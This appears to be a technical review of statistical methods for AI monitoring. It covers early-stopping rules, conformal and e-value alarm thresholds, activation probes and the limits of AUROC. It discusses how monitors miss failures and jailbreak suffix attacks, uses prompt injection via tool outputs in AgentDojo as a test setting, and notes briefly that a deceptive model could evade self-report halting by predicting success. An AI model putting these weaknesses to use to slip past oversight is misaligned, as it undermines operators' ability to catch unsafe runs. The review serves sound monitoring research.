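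Directed sampling should be more useful for showing that a network is bad. Asiaee tested this by trying to prove that a network with a fidelity of about 55% was below 70%. A sampler that learned from earlier disagreements took a median of 118 tests, compared with 201 for one with fixed preferences and 88 for plain random sampling. Asiaee concludes that the learning sampler helps to find failures, but it beat random sampling in only three of five matched comparisons, which is too few to show an advantage.

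Hsu and Shekhar were also surprised when they used earlier models' results to choose which benchmark questions to ask a new model. On some data sets, choosing questions uniformly at random worked better than their more elaborate rules. If a rule rarely picks some questions, the answers to those questions get very large weights, so the gambler has to keep the stakes small to avoid going bankrupt on a single answer. For a candidate accuracy of 50%, the largest safe stake is 0.67 under uniform sampling and 0.095 if the rule picks one question a tenth as often as uniform sampling would.

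### A certified rule that never triggers

Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, measured how far users can trust a system's answers, without using the system's activations. The method is to put the same question to the system up to 20 times and rank the answers by how often they appear. Stopping as soon as the most common answer is clear would save calls.

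The certified stopping rule looks at the lead, which is the share of the most common answer minus the share of the runner-up. After k answers, it stops if the lead is greater than

3√(ln(2k(k+1)/δ) / 2k),

where δ is the allowed probability of picking the wrong answer as the most common one. The k(k+1) term divides the error budget among all possible looks. The factor of 3 is there because the proof lets the true favourite's share be wrong by one square root and a rival's share by two, whatever the number of possible answers.

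With δ = 5% and k = 20, the formula gives a required lead of 1.48. A lead can't be greater than 1, so the rule can't stop after 20 answers even if they are all identical. The required lead first drops below 1 at 53 answers. Since the budget was 20, the rule never stopped early.

Mouzouni's conclusion that certified stopping saves nothing at ordinary budgets is true only of that rule. A much simpler rule would stop if the first five answers agree and otherwise use the whole budget. An answer that isn't the most common one has a probability of at most 1/2, so the chance that the first five answers all agree on such an answer is at most 1/32, or 3.1%, which is within the same 5% limit.

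Easy questions were also common. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the older model GPT-4.1 gave the same answer all ten times on 89% of the questions. Stopping after five calls on these questions and making ten on the rest would take about 5.6 calls per question, 44% fewer than always making ten. The certificate would cover only the questions where the rule stops early.

Mouzouni tested a cheaper rule that has no certificate. It applies a Hoeffding bound after every answer, although the bound is meant for two possible answers and a single look. The rule can stop after nine answers at the earliest. For GPT-4.1, it used an average of 9.9 to 10.5 answers per question on four benchmarks. That is 47–51% fewer than always asking 20 times, but between 1% fewer and 5% more than always asking ten times, as Mouzouni did in the main experiments.

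This rule no longer guarantees that the answer it stops on is the system's most common one, because it doesn't correct for repeated checks or for questions with more than two possible answers. It does keep Mouzouni's main guarantee, which is that, with a chosen probability such as 90%, a short list of the top answers either contains an acceptable answer or carries a warning that the acceptable ones may be missing. A set of calibration questions determines how long the list has to be. The guarantee holds because the rule treats calibration questions and new questions alike and never uses the correct answers.

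Calibrating with a fixed number of answers and then stopping early on new questions would break this guarantee. Monitor operators face the same problem, so if they plan to stop reading runs early, they should set the threshold using calibration runs stopped by the same rule.

An answer can also be wrong even when we are sure it is the most common one. On MMLU, GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong on 21.2% of questions with one sample and on 20.0% with twenty. Most of the extra calls only confirmed mistakes or answers that were already correct.

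### When stopping pays

Stopping early saves the most when the budget is large, the scores vary little and the average is far from the threshold. A rough formula shows how these fit together. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scores and Δ the distance between the true average and the threshold. A gambler who stakes λ adds about λΔ − λ²σ²/2 per test to the logarithm of the money. The best stake is Δ/σ², which adds Δ²/(2σ²). Reaching $20 requires a total of ln 20 ≈ 3, so the number of tests is about

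6σ²/Δ².

Halving the distance to the threshold therefore quadruples the number of tests. If the scores are so steady that the best stake would exceed Asiaee's limit of 1/2, the number of tests is instead about 6/Δ. In the experiments with GPT-2, the 13-head circuit was 2.2 percentage points above the 95% target and took 357 tests, while the 7-head circuit was only 0.9 points above it and took 1,545.

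The formula also explains why stopping early can save many tests, even though a well-planned fixed number of tests is just as fast on the 256-unit MNIST network. Researchers rarely know the distance beforehand, so a fixed plan has to allow for a small one. Such a plan needs about 1,800 tests to have an 80% chance of certifying the 128-unit network, whose fidelity is 91.7%. Using the same plan for every network would mean running 1,800 tests on the 256-unit one too, where betting stops after 64.

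The number of tests betting needs is harder to predict for close calls. The 128-unit network took 4,725 tests in the main experiment, but the median over five other attempts was 1,217. Suppose nine networks in ten are as clear as the 256-unit one and the tenth takes 4,725 tests. Betting then averages about 530 tests per network, less than a third of the number in the fixed plan. If most networks were close calls, the fixed plan could easily be the better choice.

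### Letting the easy cases leave first

Much of this saving is lost if easy cases have to keep running until the hard ones are settled. In a simulated leaderboard, Khosravi and Huo tested which models were among the top three. They used 22% of the full evaluation when they stopped testing each model as soon as its own status was clear, but 84% when they stopped all the models together, because testing had to continue until the closest comparison was settled.

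They also replayed the recorded results of 395 real language models on MMLU. Deciding whether each model was in the top three took 6.2% of the full evaluation, because most models were so far from third place that a few questions were enough. For the twenty highest-scoring models alone, it took 31%. The 395-model test still took about four times as much work in total, equivalent to testing 24 models in full, compared with six for the top twenty.

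Researchers can drop models one at a time and keep the anytime-valid guarantee if they shuffle the questions before they start, decide which models to drop using only the scores they have seen, and never bring a dropped model back. After a model is dropped, the evidence in each comparison involving it stays at its last value. Khosravi and Huo note that freezing the evidence at its highest past value instead can break the guarantee.

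The same approach could work for interpretability researchers who test many circuits or features on the same prompts. Asiaee suggests using the confidence bounds to discard poor circuits early and run the remaining tests on the stronger candidates, but hasn't tried it.

Researchers who want only one early look don't need anytime-valid methods. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, studied whether models mention the facts that influence their answers. (A chain of thought, or CoT, is the reasoning a model writes before answering.) They removed one fact at a time, such as a patient's sex, from a prompt and measured how much less often the model gave the answer of interest. On a thyroid diagnosis task, sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that the small model Qwen3-8B could reach only by reasoning in writing,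 yet the model almost never mentioned this influence.

Measuring such effects takes many samples because the model's answers vary between attempts. With 500 patients, 22 facts and 2,000 chains of thought per condition, the thyroid task alone would have required 23 million chains, or roughly a thousand hours on an A100 graphics processor. Most facts have little effect, so Bürger and colleagues split the sampling into two stages. They generated 2,000 chains with all the facts present but at first only 200 with each fact removed. If removing a fact seemed to change the frequency of the answer by less than 3 percentage points, they dropped that fact for that patient. Otherwise they continued sampling until they had 2,000 chains.

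This usually cut the amount of sampling by a factor of two to five. On the thyroid task, the first stage limits the reduction to a factor of about seven, because dropping every fact would still leave 6,400 of the original 46,000 chains per patient.

Dropping a fact after the first stage is like giving an early all-clear, and the researchers could calculate the risk because they had planned this check in advance. They wanted to keep facts with effects of at least 8 percentage points. In the worst case, the first stage drops a fact with an effect of exactly 8 points 9% of the time. The risk falls to 3% for an effect of 10 points and below 0.1% for one of 15 points. A 9% chance of a miss might be too high for a monitor that screens for serious harm, but here it only meant that the study would lose some borderline cases.

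The early look also can't make an unimportant fact pass the final test, because surviving facts still have to show an effect of more than 8 points in a larger sample. However, some facts will pass that test because their effect was overestimated by chance. Reusing the same chains to calculate how often the model should have mentioned those facts would then exaggerate that figure and make the model look less open than it is. Bürger and colleagues therefore used one batch of 1,000 chains per condition to select the facts and a separate batch of 1,000 to measure them. This doubled the number of chains for every fact they kept, which used up part of what the early look had saved.

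## Replay experiments: raising an alarm before an output is finished

Researchers usually test early alarms by replay. They take finished runs with known outcomes, feed each one to a monitor step by step, and note where the monitor would have raised an alarm. Up to that step, the recording contains the same data a live monitor would have received, so researchers can measure false alarms, power and detection delay from one replay.

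Most of these experiments use a verifier instead of a probe, and most try to catch wrong answers or failed tasks instead of harm. Often a quarter or more of the runs fail, so halting failures early saves the agent a lot of computation. If only one run in 10,000 is unsafe, halting the unsafe ones saves almost no computation. The savings in these experiments therefore don't carry over to safety monitoring, but the statistical methods do, along with the ways they failed.

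### E-valuator: learning the likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratios in the earlier examples came from known firing rates. E-valuator, Sadhuka and colleagues' test for predicting whether an agent will succeed, estimates these ratios from the scores a verifier gives after each step.

The operators first split their labelled runs in half. On one half, they train a separate classifier for each step, which predicts from all the scores so far whether the run will succeed. If the classifier gives a probability of success g, and a share π of all runs succeed, the estimated likelihood ratio is

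(1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π).

Suppose 60% of runs succeed, and after step 3 the classifier puts the probability of success at 20%. The odds of failure are then 0.8/0.2 = 4, and multiplying by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 to correct for the base rate gives a ratio of 6. These scores are therefore about six times as likely in a run that fails as in one that succeeds. If the scores contain no information, the classifier predicts 60% and the ratio is 1.

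The operators then apply the classifiers to the successful runs in the other half and record the highest ratio that each run reaches. They use these maximums to choose a threshold that, with high confidence, at most a share α of successful runs will ever exceed. A new run triggers an alarm the first time its ratio exceeds the threshold. As before, calibrating on complete runs accounts for the repeated checks.

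Bad estimates of the ratio reduce power but can't invalidate the false-alarm guarantee, because operators calibrate the threshold using the same estimates. Operators lose this protection if they instead use 1/α, the threshold that exact e-processes allow. When Sadhuka and colleagues tried a variant of that threshold with their estimated ratios, the false alarm rate exceeded the limit on four of six datasets.

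One of these was HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. An agent searched for the answers, and after each tool call Claude Haiku 3.5 estimated the probability that the agent would succeed. With a false alarm limit of 40%, the results were:

| Alarm rule | False alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score falls below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Raw score falls below a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
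| Estimated ratio, variant of the 1/α threshold | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

Power is hard to compare when the false alarm rates differ this much. But the two raw-score rules differ only in their thresholds, so an operator could choose between them at random for each run. Using the strict threshold 60% of the time and the loose one 40% would give about 31% false alarms and 55% power. E-valuator has 78% power at the same false alarm rate, so combining the scores from several steps helped.

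A 31% false alarm rate would still be useless for catching rare harm, since it would mean about 310,000 false alarms in the earlier example of a million runs. The main problem is that the verifiers were weak. Their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a better score than a randomly chosen failure, averaged between 0.59 and 0.70. Guessing gives 0.5.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, halting runs with E-valuator reduced token use to 84% of the original. Accuracy fell from 57% to 49% because some halted runs would have succeeded, so tokens per correct answer fell by only about 2%. The other rules that used verifier scores needed over 98% of the original tokens for similar accuracy. The best result on any dataset kept 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens, which is 11% fewer tokens per correct answer.

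### A single fixed threshold

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, asked whether the likelihood ratio is necessary. Their monitor raises an alarm at the first step where the verifier's safety score falls below a fixed threshold. To choose the threshold, they use a method called conformal risk control. If k of the n safe calibration runs would trigger an alarm, the false alarm limit is ε, and the threshold is as high as possible while

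(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

With 199 safe calibration runs and a limit of 5%, at most nine of those runs may trigger an alarm. If a new safe run comes from the same population, its lowest score is equally likely to have any rank among the lowest scores of all 200 runs. The new run triggers an alarm only if its lowest score is among the ten lowest, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%.

This limits the false alarm rate only on average over possible calibration sets, but it needs only 19 safe runs for a 5% limit. Being 95% confident that a particular threshold meets that limit takes 59. Schirmer and colleagues also tested a stricter version that gives this kind of confidence.

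They compared both versions with E-valuator on MATH problems. The solutions came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. The fixed thresholds raised alarms about halfway through the wrong solutions, while E-valuator raised them much later. The stricter fixed threshold had about the same power as E-valuator with a calibrated threshold.

The anytime-valid version of E-valuator, which uses a threshold of 1/α, exceeded its false alarm limit on the Mistral solutions at both 5% and 10%. Errors in the estimated ratio are one likely reason. Run length may be another, and better classifiers wouldn't fix it. In Sadhuka and colleagues' algorithm, the classifier for each step learns only from runs that reach that step, but the base rate comes from all runs. Suppose 80% of failing runs and 50% of successful ones continue past step 5. Reaching step 6 is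 then evidence of failure and raises the ratio by a factor of 1.6, even if the scores contain no information. Ending at step 5 is evidence of success, but the ratio stays the same when a run ends there. The expected multiplier in a successful run is therefore 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.3 instead of 1, so the gambler's odds are no longer fair. Calibrating the threshold on complete runs corrects for this error too.

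### Why the two studies disagree about speed

Sadhuka and colleagues found that E-valuator was faster than a calibrated threshold on raw scores. On MATH with a 30% limit, E-valuator took an average of 5.5 steps to flag a failing run, and every competing method took at least 6.8. The stricter version of Schirmer and colleagues' rule is nearly the same as that threshold, but they found that it was faster than E-valuator on problems from the same dataset.

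Part of the disagreement may come from how they measure speed. Schirmer and colleagues divide the step of the alarm by the length of the run, and average this only over unsafe runs that the monitor caught. Suppose monitor A catches 40 of 100 unsafe ten-step runs, all at step 5. Monitor B catches the same 40 at step 5 and another 40 at step 9. B is never slower than A, but its average delay is 70% of the run, compared with 50% for A. Counting each missed run as ten steps makes B faster, with an average of 7.6 steps compared with 8.0 for A.

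Sadhuka and colleagues average over failing runs but don't specify how they count those that never trigger an alarm. If they count them at full length, E-valuator's lead could come entirely from catching more failures. Its greater delay in Schirmer and colleagues' study could come from catching more of the difficult failures, and they note that the E-valuator monitors detected more wrong solutions.

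Schirmer and colleagues also tested the monitors on FineHarm, a dataset of harmful and harmless answers, with a verifier trained to detect harm token by token. There the fixed thresholds had both the highest power and the shortest delay. Their power was close to 1, so missing the difficult cases can't be the whole explanation for their short delays.

The quality of the verifier probably matters more. Sadhuka and colleagues used an older verifier on MATH, with an AUC of 0.69. When each score is weak evidence, a monitor needs several, and a likelihood ratio is a good way to combine them. With a verifier whose score drops sharply at the first mistake, one low score is enough, and estimating a separate ratio for every step mostly adds noise. A brief attack in a long harmless conversation is more like the second case, if the probe reacts strongly to it.

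To compare speed fairly, researchers could give both monitors the same false alarm rate and report the share of all unsafe runs each has caught by a given step. They could also compare monitors at the same catch rate. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) did this for software agents and found that its monitor saved 15.7% of tokens, while two competitors that caught the same share of failures saved about 10%. This difference can only come from when the monitors raised their alarms and which failures they caught.

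### When halting failures pays

Halting a run that would have succeeded wastes everything the agent has spent on it. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, included this loss when they replayed coding agents' attempts to fix real software bugs. They divided the total cost of running and monitoring the agents by the number of successful runs that the monitor left alone. Let g be the share of the agents' cost that early stops avoid, m the monitor's cost as a share of the agents' cost, and r the share of successful runs that the monitor halts. The cost per success changes by a factor of

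(1 − g + m)/(1 − r),

so it falls only if g is greater than m + r.

Their monitor consists of five small language models that read the agent's three most recent steps and estimate the probability of failure. It checks a run at step 5 and every three steps after that. To set the threshold, Liang and colleagues took the highest score in each successful calibration run and aimed to halt at most 5% of such runs. The result varied enormously:

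| Benchmark and agent | Successful runs halted | Failing runs halted | Change in cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.0% | 5.0% | −4.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | +0.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.8% | 43.5% | −24.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.4% | 19.8% | −30.6% |

In the first row, monitoring cost about 1.5% as much as running the agent, so early stops must have avoided about 7% of the agent's cost. That saving came from halting only 6 of 119 failures. It depends on a few long runs. In a slightly larger set of runs on the same benchmark, the monitor halted eight failures, and three of them accounted for 66% of the cost avoided.

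With the same agent and threshold, the monitor halted 40 of 144 successful runs on SWE-bench Pro. It ranked runs almost as well as before, with an AUC of 0.61 instead of 0.62. But successful runs on Pro are longer, with a median of 16 steps instead of 13, and Liang and colleagues suggest that the extra checks gave these runs more chances to cross the threshold. The scores of successful runs may also have shifted. The cost per success still fell by 24%, so an operator who looked only at cost would not notice that the false-alarm rate was more than five times its target.

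A more accurate model can also cost more than it saves. On Verified, Claude Opus 5 ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs better than the small models did, with an AUC of 0.75 compared with 0.56. Halting runs based on its judgments avoided 16% of the agent's cost, but obtaining those judgments added 45%, and the cost per success rose by 35%.

*BAGEN* (2026) tested halting a run when the agent itself predicts that it can't finish, which requires no separate monitor. This saved 28–64% of the tokens in failing runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The rule is attractive for ordinary failures, but a deceptive model could avoid being halted by predicting success.

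### Betting on readable rules

*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used human-readable rules instead of a verifier. A search program built the rules from 5,356 simple conditions on the agent's past steps, such as repeated commands, tool errors and too few edits. The final monitor has seven rules and fires at every step where at least one holds.

The monitor fires often even when nothing is wrong. In about 90% of successful training runs, it had fired on no more than 68% of the steps so far at every check. In about 40% of failing runs, it had fired on at least 88% at every check. The test for halting a run starts with an imaginary $1, which is bet on the firing rate being above 78%, the midpoint of those two rates. The run halts when the money reaches $100. With the stake that Chen and colleagues use, each firing multiplies the money by about 1.066, so the test can't halt a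 run before step 73 even if the monitor fires at every step.

On 120 new coding tasks, it halted 29 of 98 failing runs and 3 of 22 successful ones, and saved 34% of all tokens. Tokens per success fell by only about 24%, because three successes were lost. The saving is much larger than StopLoss achieved on Verified, but over 80% of these runs were failures, so there was far more to save.

The observed false alarm rate was 13.6%, which is consistent with the $100 threshold. The threshold allows a 1% chance of a false alarm from a lucky streak, and Chen and colleagues also allow 10% of successful runs to have firing rates that really are too high, so the limit is at least 11%. With only 22 successful runs, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 35%.

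Their theorem is unusual because it allows the same runs to be used both to choose the rules and to calibrate them. In exchange, it assumes that new runs resemble the old ones within each class, and that leaving out one training run would rarely change the monitor's behaviour much. The proof has been verified with the proof checker Lean, but whether a particular set of learned rules is that stable has to be tested empirically.

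### Stopping once the answer has settled

None of the monitors so far gives an early all-clear, which would provide most of the savings in safety monitoring. The closest equivalent in these experiments is early exit, in which a reasoning model stops reasoning once its answer is unlikely to change. Either is a mistake if the skipped part would have changed the answer or verdict.

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, interrupted models at set points, asked for a provisional answer, and used a small classifier to decide whether to stop. The classifier uses the model's confidence, the agreement between successive answers and the amount of reasoning so far. They limited the share of questions that the model would have answered correctly with full reasoning but got wrong after stopping early.

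They certify a threshold with Learn-then-Test, which starts with the most cautious threshold and uses calibration questions to test whether the share of lost questions is below the limit. If that threshold passes, the method tests a slightly less cautious one, and so on until one fails. An unsafe threshold can be approved only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, so each test can use the full 5% error probability. A 5% limit on the share of lost questions again requires at least 59 calibration questions.

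At these sample sizes, the token savings depend heavily on the choice of test. Across 15 combinations of model and task, the classifier saved an average of 22.7% of tokens with an exact binomial test, compared with 0.9% with Hoeffding's inequality.

But a certified fixed limit on the number of tokens, the same for every question, saved 20.5%. The classifier did much better than this limit on some tasks and worse on others. With Qwen3-32B, it saved 50.6% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 33.6% for the fixed limit. On MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, it saved 19.2%, compared with 33.4% for the fixed limit. Part of the reason is that the model answers many MMLU-Pro questions wrongly even with full reasoning, so cutting its reasoning short on those questions loses nothing, and a fixed limit does so whenever the reasoning is long.

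Dong and colleagues also tested a rule that combines activations, early stopping and a statistical guarantee. It replaces the provisional answers with a linear classifier on the activations of one layer at the latest token. With Qwen3-8B and a limit of 5% lost questions, the savings were:

| Task | Fixed token limit | Classifier on provisional answers | Classifier on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
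| MATH-500 | 13.7% | 25.2% | 14.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 31.1% | 26.0% | 18.9% |

The activation rule lost only 2.2% and 3.3% of questions, so it stayed within its limit. It saved little because its classifier was weak, with AUCs of 0.69 and 0.73. The experiment tested one linear classifier on one model, and a better classifier might save much more. But it shows that a stopping rule with a valid guarantee isn't necessarily better than a token limit.

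The guarantees also failed when Dong and colleagues moved a rule to a new task. Both the fixed limits and the classifiers on provisional answers lost more than 5% of questions in 18 of 44 such moves. Nearly all of these moves went from a task with short reasoning to one with longer reasoning. One classifier calibrated on grade-school problems lost 21.6% of questions on competition mathematics. Recalibrating on the new task brought the average loss below 5% in every case.

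### Fewer chains instead of shorter ones

A reasoning model can also answer each question several times and take a majority vote. To save tokens, the DeepConf method stops a chain of thought when the model's confidence, averaged over the last 2,048 tokens, falls too low. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, compared this with generating fewer chains and letting each one finish.

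A small model generated 16 chains for each of 500 mathematics problems, and Mallappa replayed stopping rules on the finished chains, including CUSUM, a classical method for detecting a sustained drop. On the harder problems, generating fewer chains was at least as accurate as the stopping rules at every level of compute. At half the full compute, it reached 90.0% accuracy, while the best stopping rule reached 88.4%. On the easier problems, all the methods were within 0.6 percentage points of each other at moderate savings. The two groups had only 200 and 300 problems, so gaps under about a point mean little. Confidence-based stopping therefore showed no advantage, but the results don't establish that it does harm. It may also work better with the larger models for which its inventors reported gains.

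The likely reason is that the confidence score mostly measures chain length. Long chains are more often wrong, and ranking chains from shortest to longest gave an AUC of 0.72 on the harder problems, compared with 0.59 for DeepConf's score. After Mallappa removed the effect of length, the score's AUC was 0.49, no better than guessing.

Length affects the score because DeepConf uses the lowest average reached in the chain, which can fall but never rise as the chain grows. Averaging over 2,048 tokens would cancel most random noise, but the model's confidence drifts slowly, so longer chains keep reaching new lows. A monitor that raises an alarm based on the highest score so far has the same problem, so operators should check whether it beats a simple count of steps, and whether long safe runs trigger most of the false alarms.

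### From verifiers to activations

E-valuator and a fixed threshold both keep their false alarm guarantees when they use a probe's scores instead of a verifier's, but the number of unsafe runs they catch depends on the probe.

For the Mistral solutions, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier with the lowest probability that the model had assigned to any token it wrote in each step. The model computes these probabilities anyway, so this signal takes almost no extra computation. At a false alarm limit of about 30%, power fell from above 0.9 to about 0.5.

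Token probabilities measure how likely a model is to produce each possible next word, and a model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer. A probe might predict failures better because it reads activations from before the final output and is trained on labelled failures. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) used probes to stop agents early. It found that monitoring behaviour alone was consistently weaker, and that adding behaviour to the probe didn't help. However, *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) found that, for web-browsing agents, observable behaviour worked as well as or better than internal signals at all eight false alarm settings it compared. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the second paper's internal signals were calibrated measures of the model's uncertainty.

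A probe can also score well without detecting any mistake, because the length of the reasoning, the form of the answer and the difficulty of the problem all predict failure, as *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) warns. For example, a probe that mainly recognises difficult tasks may raise an alarm at the first step, before anything has gone wrong, and its detection delay would look excellent. A good control is to compare runs of the same task and include a baseline that uses only length, as *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) does.

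A good AUC doesn't guarantee useful alarms either. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) replayed 1,882 agent runs with a monitor whose AUC was 0.745. With a false alarm limit of 5%, it caught 4.8% of the failures, about what random alarms would achieve. On another dataset, where the AUC was only slightly higher at 0.779, it caught 31% of unsafe runs. The AUC averages over all thresholds, but the number of unsafe runs caught with few false alarms depends on how they score against the small share of safe runs that look most suspicious. If those safe runs score as high as the unsafe ones, the monitor can't catch many unsafe runs, no matter how well it ranks the rest.

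## Experiments on activation probes at fixed false-alarm budgets

Operators have to set a live monitor's threshold before they know what the traffic will contain. In most experiments in this section, researchers chose a probe's threshold on one set of cases to allow a false alarm rate of 5% or 10%, then counted the alarms on another set. Only one of the monitors stops early, and its stopping rule has no error guarantee.

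### Gao's four settings

Gao used the same method to test activation probes in four settings. In MUP, which uses the high-stakes data of McKenzie and colleagues, the monitor detects whether a user's message involves high stakes. In LASR, it predicts whether a small Llama model will refuse a request, before the model writes anything. In AgentDojo, a tool's output contains an attacker's hidden instructions, and the monitor predicts whether an agent will carry them out. In ST-WebAgentBench, an agent operates customer-management software through a browser, and the monitor predicts whether it will fail its task.

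In each setting, Gao compared a text-only monitor, an activation-only probe, and a joint monitor that combines them. Gao used safe calibration cases to set each threshold to the lowest value that kept the false alarm rate within the limit with 95% confidence, and fixed it before testing. With 100 safe cases in AgentDojo, the threshold for the 5% limit was the second-highest score, and the threshold for the 10% limit was the fifth-highest.

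An AgentDojo case consists of ten attempts at the same task. A case counts as a false alarm if the monitor flags any of its safe attempts, and as caught if the monitor flags any of its unsafe ones. Of the 82 test cases, 75 included a safe attempt and 38 an unsafe one, so 31 count towards both rates. At the 5% limit, the monitors caught the following:

| Setting | Safe calibration cases | Text monitor | Activation probe | Joint monitor |
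|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUP | 69 | 37.8% | 50.0% | 64.2% |
| LASR | 372 | 61.3% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 2 of 38 | 2 of 38 | 1 of 38 |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

Gao's main AgentDojo probe reads the activation at the last token. A secondary version averages the activations over the whole request. It ranked single attempts very well, with an AUROC (called AUC in the previous section) of 0.922, but it caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% false-alarm limit and four at the 10% limit.

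At the 10% limit, the main probe caught 20 of the 38, but it raised false alarms on 14 of the 75 safe cases, or 18.7%. The joint monitor raised them on 15, or 20.0%. If the test cases had come from the same population as the calibration cases, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been only 0.17%. The text monitor also raised 15, so the test tasks probably differed in a way that affected every monitor, and activations probably weren't especially fragile.

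Gao labels this result insufficient because the test had only 38 unsafe cases, fewer than the minimum of 40 Gao had set in advance. Still, the 95% interval for two catches out of 38 is 0.6% to 17.8%, so the main probe almost certainly misses most unsafe cases at that threshold. The catches were concentrated in one group of tasks involving the messaging service Slack. The text monitor's two false alarms at the 5% limit were in the same group, where its false alarm rate was 14%, compared with 2.7% overall.

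The results also depend on counting ten attempts as one case. When Gao recalculated the 5% thresholds with one attempt per case, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases instead of 2 of 38. With more attempts, a safe case has more chances to produce a high score, which raises the threshold. So an operator whose agents never retry a task can't use the threshold or the error rates from the ten-attempt test.

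On ST-WebAgentBench, the probe had an AUROC of 0.874, but the 23 safe calibration cases were too few to set a finite threshold at either false alarm limit. The 5% limit requires at least 59 cases and the 10% limit at least 29. The procedure set the threshold to infinity, so the monitor never raised an alarm. On a dashboard, this would look like a perfect false alarm rate, but Gao reports it as an abstention.

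Adding activations to the text monitor helped in MUP and LASR. In MUP, it raised the share caught at the 5% false-alarm limit by 26 percentage points, but the gain at the 10% limit was small enough to be chance. In LASR, the gains were 11 points at the 5% limit and 4 at the 10% limit. Some LASR test requests were also in the training data, but the gain at the 5% limit was still 8 points after Gao removed them.

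How impressive this result is depends on how good the text monitor is, and the one in MUP used only simple word statistics. Gao points out that a fixed model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain information about the outcome that the text lacks. A good enough reader of the text could match any probe, so a probe's main advantage is that it takes little compute.

A monitor has what Gao calls alarm-policy validity if it has enough calibration cases, stays within its false-alarm limit on new cases, and catches a useful share of the unsafe ones. The target, set in advance, was to catch 80% of unsafe cases at both false-alarm limits, and none of the four settings reached it.

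### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots a monitor's power against its false alarm rate as the threshold falls. The curve covers false alarm rates from 0 to 100%, but an operator who allows at most 5% can use only the part from 0 to 5%.

Suppose that 8 of 100 safe cases score higher than every unsafe case, and the other 92 score lower than all of them. A random unsafe case then outscores a random safe one 92% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.92. A threshold that allows only five false alarms is higher than every unsafe score, so the monitor catches no unsafe cases, although it would catch all of them if eight false alarms were allowed.

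In general, a monitor can catch nothing at a false alarm rate of α even if its AUROC is as high as 1 − α. Above that, its power is at least

(AUROC − (1 − α)) / α.

An AUROC of 0.96 guarantees a power of only 20% at a 5% false-alarm limit, and at a 1% limit even an AUROC of 0.992 guarantees no more. Most monitors do better than this worst case, but AUROC alone is not enough to tell which ones.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) describes a real monitor that came close to the worst case. The paper tested four detectors of jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse) on four language models. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them malicious. For one family of attacks on Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942. It caught 11% of these attacks at a false alarm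 rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%.

Attacks in this family add an optimised suffix to the end of a harmful request. On Llama-3, MTK caught 97% of 850 harmful requests without the suffix but only 0.7% with it. A simple check for improbable text caught every attack in the original family on three of the four models, even at a 1% false alarm limit. The same check caught only 9–17% of attacks on average across all twelve families, so it is useful alongside a probe but can't replace one.

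The linear probe in this study had an average AUROC of 0.88 to 0.95, depending on the model, but it caught between 19% and 42% of attacks at a 1% false alarm limit. These averages overstate performance if attackers can choose the family that the monitor misses. Improving detection of one family can also reduce detection of the others. When Tehabsim and colleagues added examples of the suffix attack to MTK's reference prompts, its power against that attack on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, but its average power against the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change did not improve detection of the suffix attack, and power against the other families fell from 47% to about 10%.

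Developers who choose probes by AUROC may therefore choose the wrong one. Gao retrained the LASR probe to rank cases well only at false alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it caught 81% of positive cases instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. However, Gao had already seen the test results before retraining the probe, and a version aimed at the 5% limit caught 57% instead of 72%. The experiment doesn't establish that training for the relevant range of false alarm rates works, though the idea is sensible.

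### Detecting a failure and warning of it

AUROC also doesn't measure when an alarm comes. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied alarm timing using a failure with a clear starting point. Language models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves until they reach a length limit, here 4,096 tokens. They marked the first token of each loop and trained linear probes to recognise a coming loop from 256 tokens before it. They set thresholds so that at most 5% of healthy responses in a validation set triggered an alarm.

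| Model | AUROC | Looping responses caught | Caught before the loop, as a share of those caught | The same for random alarms | Median time of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 0.999 | 100% | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.999 | 100% | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral-7B | 0.992 | 99% | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

The AUROCs are nearly identical, but only the Apertus and Llama probes usually gave a warning. A rule that flags a response when it reaches the length limit also had an AUROC of about 0.999 on all three models, although it can't raise an alarm until the last token.

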